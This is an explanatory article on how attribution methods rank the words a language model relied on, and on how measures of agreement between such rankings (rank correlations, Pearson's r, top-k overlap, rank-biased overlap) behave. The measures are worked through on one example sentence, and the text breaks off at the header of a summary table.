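# Comparing which words language models treat as important: agreement measures and their pitfalls

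## What a word-importance ranking is and how it is made

A word-importance ranking orders the words of a text by how much each one mattered to a language model's output. Suppose two language models both label this sentence from a film review as positive: "Slow at first, but wonderfully acted and very moving." One model's label might depend almost entirely on "wonderfully" and "moving". The other's might depend largely on "but", because the model learned from thousands of reviews that the verdict usually comes after that word. The labels don't show whether the two models relied on the same words, so researchers score every word for each model, rank the words by score and compare the rankings.

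A firm replacing its classifier with a cheaper one may find that both give the same labels on its test reviews, but still worry about reviews it hasn't tested. If the new model relies on different words, it may well fail in different places. Auditors check whether a model relies on the wrong words. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, give the example of requests for legal advice, where the answer should depend on the alleged crime and not on the person's name. Accuracy can also mislead someone choosing between two models. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism partly by words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either. Some researchers want to know whether models of different design solve a task the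 same way. Others use the pattern of scores to work out which model descends from which, as Wang, Hou and colleagues do in *ABLE* (2026).

### Models and tokens

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns numbers, for instance one score for "positive" and one for "negative". A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. One model's tokenizer may keep "wonderfully" whole while another's splits it into "wonderful" and "ly". The network then looks up a vector (an embedding) for each token.

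Most of the models researchers compare this way are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes every token's vector by mixing in the vectors of other tokens. The proportions of the mix are called attention weights, and the network computes them anew for each text from a similarity score for each pair of tokens. Developers first pretrain a transformer on a very large body of text to fill in missing words or predict the next one. They can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for one task, such as labelled film reviews.

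BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019) are pretrained transformer encoders, which means that each token's representation can depend on the tokens before and after it. To turn one into a film-review classifier, researchers add a small network on top. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) use a pooling layer to combine the token vectors into one and a classification head to turn the result into a score for each class. A standard formula converts these raw scores, called logits, into probabilities.

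Generative models, such as GPT-2, LLaMA and today's chat assistants, usually write text one token at a time. Each new token depends on the prompt and the text written so far. A generative model can also label the review if prompted to.

### The four choices behind a ranking

An importance score is a number meant to express how much one word or token of an input mattered to the model's output. An attribution method is a procedure for computing these scores. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) treat an explanation as a list of scores, one per token. Sorting the tokens by score gives a ranking.

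A word-importance ranking depends on the model, the output being explained, the attribution method, and the rule that converts the method's raw numbers into one number per word. Changing any of these can reorder the words. So if two rankings come from different models and different methods, we can't tell whether the models caused a difference between them.

"Model" here means one particular set of trained weights, so two copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same reviews from different random starting points count as two models.

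Even for a classifier, the output can be defined in several ways. It is usually the score of the predicted class, which could be the logit, the probability or the logarithm of the probability. A probability and its logarithm always rank the possible answers in the same order, but Nguyen explains in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) that they can rank the input words differently, because many attribution methods use gradients and the gradients differ. The logit's gradient involves only one class, while the log-probability's gradient subtracts from it the average of all the classes' logit gradients, weighted by their probabilities.

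A generative model has many outputs that an analyst could explain. Nguyen's example is a prompt to translate "The dog is black" into French, to which the model replies "Le chien est noir". If the analyst explains only the token "noir" and lets every earlier token receive a score, "Le chien est" may rightly score highly, since those words help to predict "noir". If the analyst holds the French words fixed and scores only the prompt, the credit should go to "black". The analyst can also explain the whole French sentence at once by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Wang and colleagues avoid free text by giving every model the same multiple-choice questions and explaining the log-probability of each option, so that the outputs to explain are the same for every model.

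### The attribution methods

Below, $f(x)$ stands for the chosen output, a single number, when the model reads the text $x$.

The cheapest method is to read off the attention weights, which the model computes anyway. In a BERT classifier researchers often take the weights with which a special token at the start of the text, written CLS, draws on each of the other tokens. Each layer has several parallel sets of weights, called heads, and a common step is to average them. The difficulty is that in the higher layers the vector at the position of "moving" already contains a good deal of "acted" and "but", so a large weight on that position isn't clearly a weight on that word. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. They average the heads of layer $l$ into a matrix $W^{(l)}$, mix it with the identity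 matrix $I$ (because each layer also adds its input, unchanged, to its output), and multiply the results from the bottom layer upwards:

$$A^{(l)} = 0.5\,W^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde{A}^{(l)} = A^{(l)}\,\tilde{A}^{(l-1)}$$

Suppose CLS draws on the position of "acted" with an average attention weight of 0.3 in layer two, and that position draws on "moving" with an average weight of 0.2 in layer one. Mixing in the identity matrix halves these weights to 0.15 and 0.1, so this path adds their product, 0.015, to the score of "moving". The matrix product sums over all such paths. In a generative model, where tokens can draw only on earlier ones, rollout favours the beginning of the text unless the analyst corrects for it. Rollout also ignores everything in the network except the attention weights, including the content of the vectors they mix, as You, Zeng and colleagues note in *When LRP Diverges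 from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025). Researchers have long disputed whether attention weights explain a model's output at all.

Gradient methods measure how steeply $f$ changes when the embedding $e_t$ of a token moves slightly. The gradient $\nabla_{e_t} f$ is a vector with as many entries as the embedding, and its norm can serve as the token's score. Another common score is input times gradient, the dot product $e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} f$, which can be negative. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that gradients explain the derivative of the output, not the output itself.

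This can go badly wrong. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a function of one input that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although the output would be 0 without it. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal and averages the gradients along the straight line from there to the real input. For each number $x_i$ in the input the score is

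$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the way from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which is the entire change in the output. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. They found that 20 to 300 points along the line usually approximate the integral well enough.

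Leave-one-out deletion needs no access to the inside of the model. The analyst removes one word, runs the model again and records the difference:

$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Suppose the model gives the review a 0.95 probability of being positive, which falls to 0.80 without "moving" and rises to 0.98 without "Slow". The scores are then 0.15 and −0.03. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016), an early source for this approach, measures the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Its negative scores mark words whose removal improves the prediction, which helps in finding out what confuses a model. The method requires one run of the model per word. Some variants replace the word with a placeholder token or a similar word instead of deleting it. Rauba and colleagues use similar words, and because a generative model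 can answer the same prompt differently each time, they sample many answers before and after the replacement and compare the two sets.

Scoring words by deleting them one at a time misses redundancy. For example, a model might output 1 if the text contains "wonderfully" or "moving", and 0 if it contains neither. When a text contains both, deleting either one leaves the output at 1, so both words score zero.

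LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, creates many versions of the sentence, each with several words removed at random. It runs the model on each version and fits a linear formula that predicts the model's output from which words are present, giving more weight to versions closer to the original sentence. The formula's coefficients are the importance scores, and the analyst limits how many words can have one.

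Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the words are the players. Write $F$ for the set of all the words and $f(S)$ for the output when only the words in $S$ are present. The score of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

This is the same as adding the words one at a time, noting how much the output changes when word $i$ is added, and averaging over all possible orders. In the redundant model above, whichever of "wonderfully" and "moving" comes first gets a credit of 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages 0.5. The nine words of the review have 512 subsets, and the number doubles with every further word. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the SHAP family of methods, showed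 that a regression like LIME's recovers the Shapley values if the versions are weighted in one particular way. Its Kernel SHAP method runs this regression on a sample of the subsets. The analyst still has to decide what it means for a word to be absent.

Layer-wise relevance propagation begins with the logit and passes it backwards through the network. At each layer every unit hands its share, called relevance, down to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. For a linear layer, in which unit $i$ with activation $z_i$ feeds unit $j$ through a weight $w_{ij}$, the rule is

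$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Apart from what the network's constant terms absorb, the relevance in each layer adds up to the logit. Attention needs a rule of its own, because there the network multiplies two computed quantities together. One version treats the attention weights as constants, and another, AttnLRP, gives half of the relevance to each factor.

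You et al. illustrate the effect of halving relevance at each multiplication with the product of 2, 3 and 4. If a network starts by multiplying 2 by 3, the inputs receive relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it starts by multiplying 3 by 4, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Both networks compute the same function, and setting any input to zero reduces the output of either from 24 to 0. With such a method, two models could therefore behave identically on every text and still produce different rankings.

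Each of these methods assumes a baseline, a path, a way of removing words or a rule for sharing out relevance. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method," and they want studies to report the assumptions along with the scores.

### From raw scores to one number per word

A gradient method produces a vector for each token, and the analyst has to reduce it to one number. Taking the vector's norm discards the sign. Input times gradient keeps the sign, so "Slow" might have a large negative score for the positive class and rank last. The same word could rank near the top if the analyst used the gradient norm or sorted by absolute value.

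When the tokenizer splits a word, the scores of its pieces must also be combined. Suppose "wonderfully" is split into "wonderful", which scores 0.30, and "ly", which scores 0.06, while the unsplit word "moving" scores 0.33. Adding the piece scores gives "wonderfully" 0.36, which ranks it above "moving", but averaging them gives 0.18, which ranks it below. Wang and colleagues add the scores, which lets them compare models whose tokenizers split the text differently.

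### Faithfulness, plausibility and two kinds of importance

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for separating an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. A ranking with "wonderfully" and "moving" at the top will look right to almost any reader, even if the model really relied on "but".

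Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions because they would trust the sensible-looking explanations, yet the highlighting would not reflect how the model reached its answer. They therefore don't want human judgement used to test faithfulness. They also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, and would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

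Visual saliency is how strongly a word stands out in a heat map, which colours each word by its score. It depends on the scores and the colour scale, regardless of what the scores measure.

A word's causal influence is how much the model's output changes when someone deletes, replaces or otherwise intervenes on the word. According to Sarpong and Commey, most attribution methods measure an association relative to a chosen reference, which is a causal effect only under assumptions that studies rarely state.

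## Agreement measures, worked through on one sentence

Once two models have each ranked the words of a sentence, researchers need a number for how well the rankings agree. Many formulas are in use, and they can give very different answers for the same two rankings. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, made up an example that brings this out. Two attribution methods, A and B, explain why a classifier calls the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great" positive:

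| | The | old | Japanese | movie | Rashomon | is | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Score from B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Rank in A | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Rank in B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 1 |

A and B could also be two models explained by the same method, and the arithmetic would be the same. Both assign nearly all the importance to "great". They rank the other six words in exactly opposite orders, but none of those six scores more than 0.06.

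### Rank correlation

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. A pair of words is concordant if both rankings put the same word ahead, and discordant if they don't. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs among $n$ words,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Seven words make 21 pairs. The six pairs that include "great" are concordant and the other 15 are discordant, so tau is (6 − 15)/21, or −0.43. Turning one ranking into the other takes 15 swaps between words with neighbouring ranks, one for each discordant pair.

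Spearman's rho uses the distance $d_i$ between the two ranks of each word:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

"The" and "is" each move five places, "old" and "Rashomon" three, "Japanese" and "movie" one, and "great" none. The squares of these moves add up to 70, so rho is 1 − 420/336, or −0.25. Because of the squaring, "The" and "is" account for 50 of the 70. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses tau for individual explanations, because it reacts more to local swaps, and rho for overall trends. On most data tau is closer to zero than rho (this example is an exception), so a tau from one study isn't directly comparable with a rho from another.

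Neither measure depends on where in the ranking a disagreement occurs. Swapping the sixth and seventh words lowers the score as much as swapping the first and second.

### The case for comparing the scores themselves

Jukić and colleagues think −0.43 is the wrong answer here, since both methods separate the one important word from the six unimportant ones. They recommend Pearson's r, which works on the scores $a_i$ and $b_i$ and their means:

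$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

For the Rashomon sentence r is 0.99.

They argue that ranks exaggerate small differences. A long text has many words with almost no importance, and these words make up most of the pairs that tau counts, even though their order is largely accidental. Words at the top can also trade places when their scores are nearly equal. Pearson's r changes little in either case because it depends on the sizes of the scores.

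The opposite case also supports them. Suppose B gave the first five words the same scores as A, but gave "is" 0.80 and "great" 0.06. Only one pair of words would be out of order, so tau would be 0.90, while Pearson's r would be −0.10. Most people would call this a serious disagreement, because A's explanation rests on "great" and B's on "is".

Jukić and colleagues also compared Pearson's r and tau on real explanations from a recurrent network and from DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), each trained on four classification datasets. r was consistently higher. They take this as a sign that trivial differences lower tau, and conclude that r is the better estimate of agreement.

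The gap between Pearson's r and Kendall's tau is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two measures run on different scales. When two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution, with no outliers and no crowded tail of near-zero words, tau equals $(2/\pi)\arcsin r$, so an r of 0.45 goes with a tau of 0.30. On one dataset of short film snippets, the recurrent network's scores from two attribution methods, DeepLIFT and Grad-SHAP, had an r of 0.45 and a tau of 0.31, so the difference in scale is enough to explain that gap. On longer IMDB film reviews, the same two methods had an r of 0.59 and a tau of 0.29, where the formula gives 0.40. Importance scores aren't normally distributed, so the formula is only a rough guide, but these results suggest that the effect Jukić and colleagues describe is real mainly for long texts.

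Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 24 of them held that scores from different attribution methods are not directly comparable. Pearson's r partly solves this problem, because multiplying all of one method's scores by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change r. Other transformations do. If one analyst uses the norm of the gradient and another uses the squared norm, they will rank the words identically but get different values of r.

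### One large score can carry the result

Without "great", Pearson's r, tau and rho on the remaining six words are all −1, or complete disagreement. Including "great" raises Pearson's r to 0.99, while tau and rho stay negative.

"Great" directly contributes 86% of the numerator of r. It also raises both means above the scores of the other six words, so each of those words has two negative deviations, whose product is positive. The six words therefore add to the apparent agreement whatever their order. If B had ranked them in the same order as A, r would have risen only from 0.994 to 0.9999, while tau would have risen from −0.43 to 1.

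That may be acceptable when the outlier is "great". But if the seventh token were a separator, the marker that BERT's tokenizer adds at the end of a text, with the same scores of 1.00 and 0.80, Pearson's r would still be 0.99 even though the methods would disagree about the order of every pair of actual words.

This is a practical problem with attention weights. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark et al., 2019) found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to separators. If attention were spread evenly, two separators in a 128-token segment would get 1/64 of it. Clark and colleagues also found that, from layer 5 upwards, changing the attention to separators would change BERT's output very little. They suspect that a head attends to separators when its function doesn't apply.

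Generative models similarly concentrate their attention on the first token. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that in a typical prompt to Llama 405B, almost 80% of the attention falls on the special token that marks the beginning. They argue that this helps the model, because attention to that token doesn't mix the vectors of other tokens together. This concentration also means that when two such models are compared, an r computed over all tokens will be high almost regardless of the text.

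An analyst can leave these tokens out. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), which compares models' attention with people's eye movements, omits special tokens and rescales the remaining weights within each sentence. The analyst may also need to exclude the first position, whichever token is there. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) describes an experiment that swaps the start token with the sixteenth token of each text. The start token still attracted attention in its new place, but so did the ordinary token that was now first. In Llama 2 7B, a measure of how strongly the first position attracts attention fell only from 0.93 to 0.92.

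*A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, warns against dropping special tokens without checking whether the attention they receive affects the output. If it does, conclusions from the ordinary words alone may be wrong. Computing agreement both with and without special tokens takes almost no extra work.

This affects rank correlations much less, at least in long texts. If two rankings put 100 words in opposite orders, adding a token that both rank first raises tau from −1 to −0.96. With six words, as in our example, it raises tau to −0.43.

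Not everyone who has compared the two approaches prefers the scores. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) had Llama models answer multiple-choice questions and then explain their answers. They scored the question's tokens, excluding punctuation and formatting, once for the answer and once for each of five explanations, then compared the scores. For the 8-billion-parameter model on commonsense questions, with a variant of Integrated Gradients, rho averaged 0.417, while cosine similarity, which is Pearson's r without subtracting the means, averaged 0.017. A gap like that could arise if the few largest scores fell on different tokens while the rest kept a similar order, as when "is" and "great" swapped scores above.

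Admoni and colleagues favour rho because it separates the explanations better. From the worst to the best of the five, rho rose from 0.34 to 0.49, while cosine similarity rose only from 0.014 to 0.020. But a noisy measure would also show a wide gap between the best and worst of five, so the spread alone doesn't show which measure is more accurate. Sometimes the choice of measure makes little difference. In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (2022), Spearman and Pearson correlations between attention and human reading hardly differed.

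### Overlap among the top words

Many users of a heat map look only at the few strongest words. Top-k overlap ignores everything else. If $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the sets of the $k$ highest-ranked words, their Jaccard similarity is

$$J = \frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{|T_A \cup T_B|}$$

For $k = 1$, both sets contain only "great", so J is 1. For $k = 3$, the sets are {"great", "is", "Rashomon"} and {"great", "The", "old"}. They share one of five distinct words, so J is 0.2. The result depends heavily on $k$, and nothing in the sentence justifies choosing three over one.

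Jaccard similarity also ignores order within the sets. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, point out that two top-ten lists with the same items in reverse order would count as very close. They were thinking of search engine results, which pose the same problem as word rankings because each list is cut off and an item on one may be missing from the other.

Fagin and colleagues' version of Kendall's measure considers every pair of items drawn from the two lists combined. A pair adds 1 to the total if the lists imply opposite orders and 0 if they imply the same order. An item on a list counts as ahead of any item missing from it. If both items are on one list and neither is on the other, the second list gives no information about their order, so the pair adds a penalty between 0 and 1, with 1/2 as the neutral choice.

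In the Rashomon sentence, the two top-3 lists contain five different words, which form ten pairs. "Great" is ahead of the other four words on both lists, so its pairs add nothing to the distance. "Is" and "Rashomon" each conflict with "The" and "old", which adds 4. The pairs "is"–"Rashomon" and "The"–"old" add 1/2 each. The total distance is 5, and the maximum, for lists with no word in common, is 12.

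Average overlap avoids choosing a single k. It takes the proportion of words shared in the top 1, the top 2 and so on down to some depth, and averages these proportions. Here the proportions down to depth 3 are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, with a mean of 0.61. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) reports average overlap alongside Jaccard similarity and a top-k version of Kendall's tau.

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, wanted a measure that could handle lists with different items, give more weight to high ranks, and change in only one direction as one looks further down the lists. They proposed rank-biased overlap. If $A_d$ is the proportion of words shared by the top $d$ of both rankings,

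$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

The parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall. At $p = 0.5$, the comparison of the top word alone gets half of the total weight, the comparison of the top two words gets a quarter, and so on. At $p = 0.9$, the comparison of the top word alone gets only a tenth.

The proportions for the Rashomon sentence, from depth 1 to depth 7, are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 3/5, 5/6 and 1. The sum runs to infinity, but the sentence has only seven words. If every depth past the end counts as full overlap, rank-biased overlap is 0.73 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.81 at $p = 0.9$. If the sum stops at depth 7 instead, the value at $p = 0.9$ drops to 0.33, and even two identical rankings would score only 0.52.

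If overlap is counted as full past the end of the rankings, 0.53 of the 0.81 comes from depth 7 and beyond, where both rankings contain every word and so must overlap completely. A value of $p$ that suits long lists of search results is therefore a poor choice for short sentences.

The same name can also refer to different formulas. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, compare LIME explanations of a patient's complaint before and after small changes, such as replacing "vomit" with "puked". The two explanations have a similarity of 0.75 by rank-biased overlap at $p = 0.5$, 0.72 by Jaccard, 0.50 by Spearman's footrule (the sum of the rank differences, without squaring), and 0.10 by what they call Kendall's tau. The formula they print for Kendall's tau counts the positions at which the lists hold different words,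 instead of counting pairs. For the Rashomon sentence, that count would give a similarity of 1/7.

Burger and colleagues then reworded symptom descriptions automatically, trying to push the similarity of the explanations below a threshold. At a threshold of 50%, they succeeded in 100% of cases under their Kendall formula, 98% under Jaccard, 24% under rank-biased overlap at $p = 0.5$ and 8% at $p = 0.9$. Someone who saw only one of these figures could conclude that LIME is very unstable or fairly robust, depending on which one they saw.

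### What random rankings would score

A top-3 Jaccard similarity of 0.2 sounds like slight agreement. For seven words it is actually less than two random rankings would score on average. Given A's top three, B's could be any of 35 sets of three words. Of these, 4 share no word with A's set, 18 share one, 12 share two and 1 shares all three. The corresponding Jaccard values are 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, so the expected value is

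$$\frac{18 \times 0.2 + 12 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 1}{35} \approx 0.30$$

If each set contains the top quarter of the words in a long text, about a quarter of A's set will also be in B's by chance. The sets then share $k/4$ words out of $2k - k/4$, so the Jaccard similarity is about 1/7.

Rank-biased overlap has a chance level too. Two random rankings of seven words share on average a proportion $d/7$ of their top $d$ words, so the formula gives a chance level of 0.28 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.75 at $p = 0.9$. The observed 0.73 at $p = 0.5$ is therefore far above chance, while the higher score of 0.81 at $p = 0.9$ is barely above it. Fagin and colleagues' distance averages 6.2 for random rankings, so the observed 5 is somewhat closer than chance. Jaccard similarity was below chance for the same two lists because it doesn't take into account that both rank "great" first.

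One common way of making such numbers comparable is to subtract the chance level and divide by the most that anyone could gain over it:

$$\frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}}$$

This turns 0.73 into 0.62, 0.81 into 0.25, and the Jaccard similarity of 0.2 into −0.15.

Tau and rho average zero for random rankings, but in a short sentence they can land far from it. Without ties, the variance of tau is

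$$\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}$$

which is a standard deviation of 0.32 for 7 words and 0.16 for 20. About 12% of random orderings of seven words would give a tau of −0.43 or lower, so on a single sentence like this one even that value means little. Rho varies more, with a variance of $1/(n-1)$ and a standard deviation of 0.41 for seven words.

If we shuffle B's seven scores among the words at random, the 0.80 lands on "great" in one shuffle out of seven, and Pearson's r is then at least 0.99 wherever the small scores fall. In the other six, r averages about −0.17. With scores this lopsided, r measures little more than whether A and B have the same top word, which top-1 overlap measures directly.

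Random order is a low baseline. Two unrelated rankings may beat it just because both favour words near the start of a text, so the largest comparison described later, of 67 models, removes the effects of position. Noise, on the other hand, makes measured agreement too low when scores vary from one run to the next, and one of the later experiments corrects for that.

### The six measures of Krishna and colleagues

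Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists about what counts as disagreement between explanations. Of these, 21 named different top features (for text, the features are words), 19 a difference in sign, 18 a different order among the top features, and 16 a different order between particular features they cared about. One participant's example was bankruptcy counting towards denying a loan in one explanation and against denying it in another. Krishna and colleagues built six measures from these answers. The values below are for the Rashomon sentence, with $k = 3$ in the first four measures.

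| Measure | What it computes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | words in both top-k sets, divided by k | 0.33 |
| Rank agreement | the same, counting only words that have the same rank in both | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | the same, counting only words whose scores have the same sign in both | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | the same, counting only words with both the same rank and the same sign | 0.33 |
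| Rank correlation | Spearman's rho over a set of features that the user chooses | −0.25 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | proportion of pairs, within a set the user chooses, that both put in the same order | 0.29 |

Some of these measures can be computed from others. Feature agreement $F$ and Jaccard similarity $J$ carry the same information, since $J = F/(2-F)$. If there are no ties, pairwise rank agreement $P$ over all the words gives $\tau = 2P - 1$. The chance level of $P$ is therefore 0.5, so 0.29 is worse than chance.

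The first four measures all equal 0.33 because "great" is the only shared word and meets every condition. Random rankings of seven words have an expected feature agreement of 3/7 (0.43) and an expected rank agreement of 1/7 (0.14), so 0.33 is below chance for feature agreement but well above chance for rank agreement. In the longer news texts that Krishna and colleagues used, rank agreement by chance is only about 0.02, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean that two explanations have nothing in common.

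### Signs, ties and zeros

Krishna and colleagues pick the top k words by the absolute value of their scores and check the sign separately. *Uncertainty Gating* also ranks by absolute value. Other studies rank words by their signed scores, from most positive to most negative.

If B's score for "great" were −0.80 instead of 0.80, the word would count heavily against a positive label in B. Ranking by absolute value would still give a tau of −0.43 and a top-1 overlap of 1. Ranking by signed score would put "great" last in B and make the two rankings exact opposites, with a tau of −1. Ranking by absolute value makes sense for finding the words a model reacts to, but checking whether two models use a word in the same way also requires comparing signs.

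Ties are common because many methods give several words a score of exactly zero. LIME does this when the analyst limits how many words can have a nonzero score, and deletion does it when removing a word doesn't change the model's output. Suppose the analyst sets every score below 0.1 to zero. Both A and B now have "great" at the top and six words tied at zero.

What tau should be in this case depends on what a tie means. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, explain the two standard answers. Tau-a is the average over all ways of breaking the ties at random. Here the six pairs with "great" stay concordant and the other 15 cancel out on average, so tau-a is 6/21, or 0.29. Tau-b corrects for the information that the ties have destroyed. If $N$ is the number of pairs and $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of pairs tied in each ranking,

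$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(N-N_A)(N-N_B)}}$$

which here is $6/\sqrt{6 \times 6} = 1$. The same explanations have gone from −0.43 to 0.29 or 1 because someone cleaned up small scores. Corsi and Urbano associate tau-a with comparing a ranking against a reference and tau-b with comparing two rankings of equal standing. SciPy, a widely used Python library, computes tau-b unless told otherwise.

Breaking ties by a fixed rule is riskier. If a program keeps tied words in sentence order, both rankings are identical and tau is 1 by accident. Corsi and Urbano found the same inflation in search results when software broke ties by document number. They also define tie-aware versions of rank-biased overlap. In the zeroed example at $p = 0.5$, the version that treats tied words as truly equal gives 1, and the version that averages over random orders gives 0.81.

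When a method gives every word a score of zero, tau-b, rho and r are undefined because their formulas divide by zero. Dropping such sentences can bias the result, because they tend to be the ones where a classifier is so confident that deleting any single word doesn't change its output.

### How many words to count, and text length

Krishna and colleagues set $k$ to 11 for their news texts, a quarter of the average length. In a text of 12 words, though, any two sets of 11 share at least 10, so feature agreement can't fall below about 0.91. In a text of 100 words, random rankings would score 0.11 on average. An average over both texts mostly reflects their lengths, and making $k$ a fixed proportion of each text's length helps reduce this problem.

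*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) uses the scores to determine $k$. It selects each word that scores higher than both its neighbours and higher than the sentence's average, so $k$ can differ between methods. In the Rashomon sentence, if the end of the sentence counts as a lower neighbour, A and B both select only "great" and agree completely.

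The rule skips a word if its neighbour scores even higher. In "very moving", for example, it might select only "moving". Kamp and colleagues see this as an advantage because the two words may belong to one signal, but the rule would also drop one of two neighbouring words even if each mattered on its own.

To compare the selections they introduced a measure called agreement@k. For each word, they compute the proportion of methods that selected it, and they average this over all words that at least one method selected. With just two methods, a shared word counts 1 and an unshared word counts 1/2, so

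$$\text{agreement@}k = \frac{1+J}{2}$$

The top-3 sets for the Rashomon sentence score 0.6 on this measure, while their Jaccard similarity is 0.2. Two sets with no words in common still score 0.5, and two sets of three words chosen at random from seven score 0.65 on average.

Kamp and colleagues tested the dynamic rule on sentence pairs averaging 21 tokens, using six attribution methods and one DistilBERT model. For gradient times input, the rule raised mean agreement by 0.10 compared with a fixed $k$ of 1 and by 0.02 compared with a fixed $k$ of 4. There was no gain over fixed values above 5. Some of the gain may come from larger sets overlapping more by chance. The average number of words the rule selected ranged from about 4.5 for a SHAP method to 7.3 for Integrated Gradients. In 21 tokens, the Jaccard similarity expected by chance rises from 0.12 for sets of four to 0.21 for sets of seven.

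They also note that these numbers are close to the roughly four words that human annotators highlighted, and suggest that the rule could estimate how many words people would choose. But scores drawn at random from a symmetric distribution would produce between five and six such peaks in 21 tokens, so the closeness may be due more to the rule than to the explanations. Unlike a fixed $k$, the rule does adapt to the length of the text.

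### Averaging over sentences or pooling the words

Studies compare rankings on hundreds or thousands of texts and have to combine the results. Most compute one value per text and take the mean, as *OASST-ETC Dataset* does with Spearman's rho. The alternative is to pool the words of all the texts and compute a single correlation.

Pooling words from different sentences can reverse the sign of a correlation. Suppose three words of a short sentence score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in A and 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in B, and three words of a longer one score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in A and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in B. Pearson's r is −1 within each sentence but +0.71 over all six words, because both methods give higher scores in the short sentence. Attention weights also tend to be higher in short texts, because they add up to 1 in every text and each word in a long one gets less on average. Two models could therefore agree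 well in a pooled analysis without agreeing about the words of any single text.

Averaging per sentence avoids this, but it weights short and long sentences equally, although the values for short ones are much noisier. In the study of human gaze, correlations were stable at around 0.6 for film-review sentences of most lengths but fluctuated for the shorter ones. With enough texts, the noise averages out. For 500 unrelated seven-word sentences, the standard deviation of the mean tau under random order is 0.32 divided by the square root of 500, or 0.014. A mean tau of 0.1 would then be clearly above chance, though still a weak agreement. A mean can also hide two very different groups of texts, so the spread is worth reporting too.

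The table lists the measures with their values for the Rashomon sentence and the average for random rankings of seven words.

| Measure | Rashomon | Random | What it rewards | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
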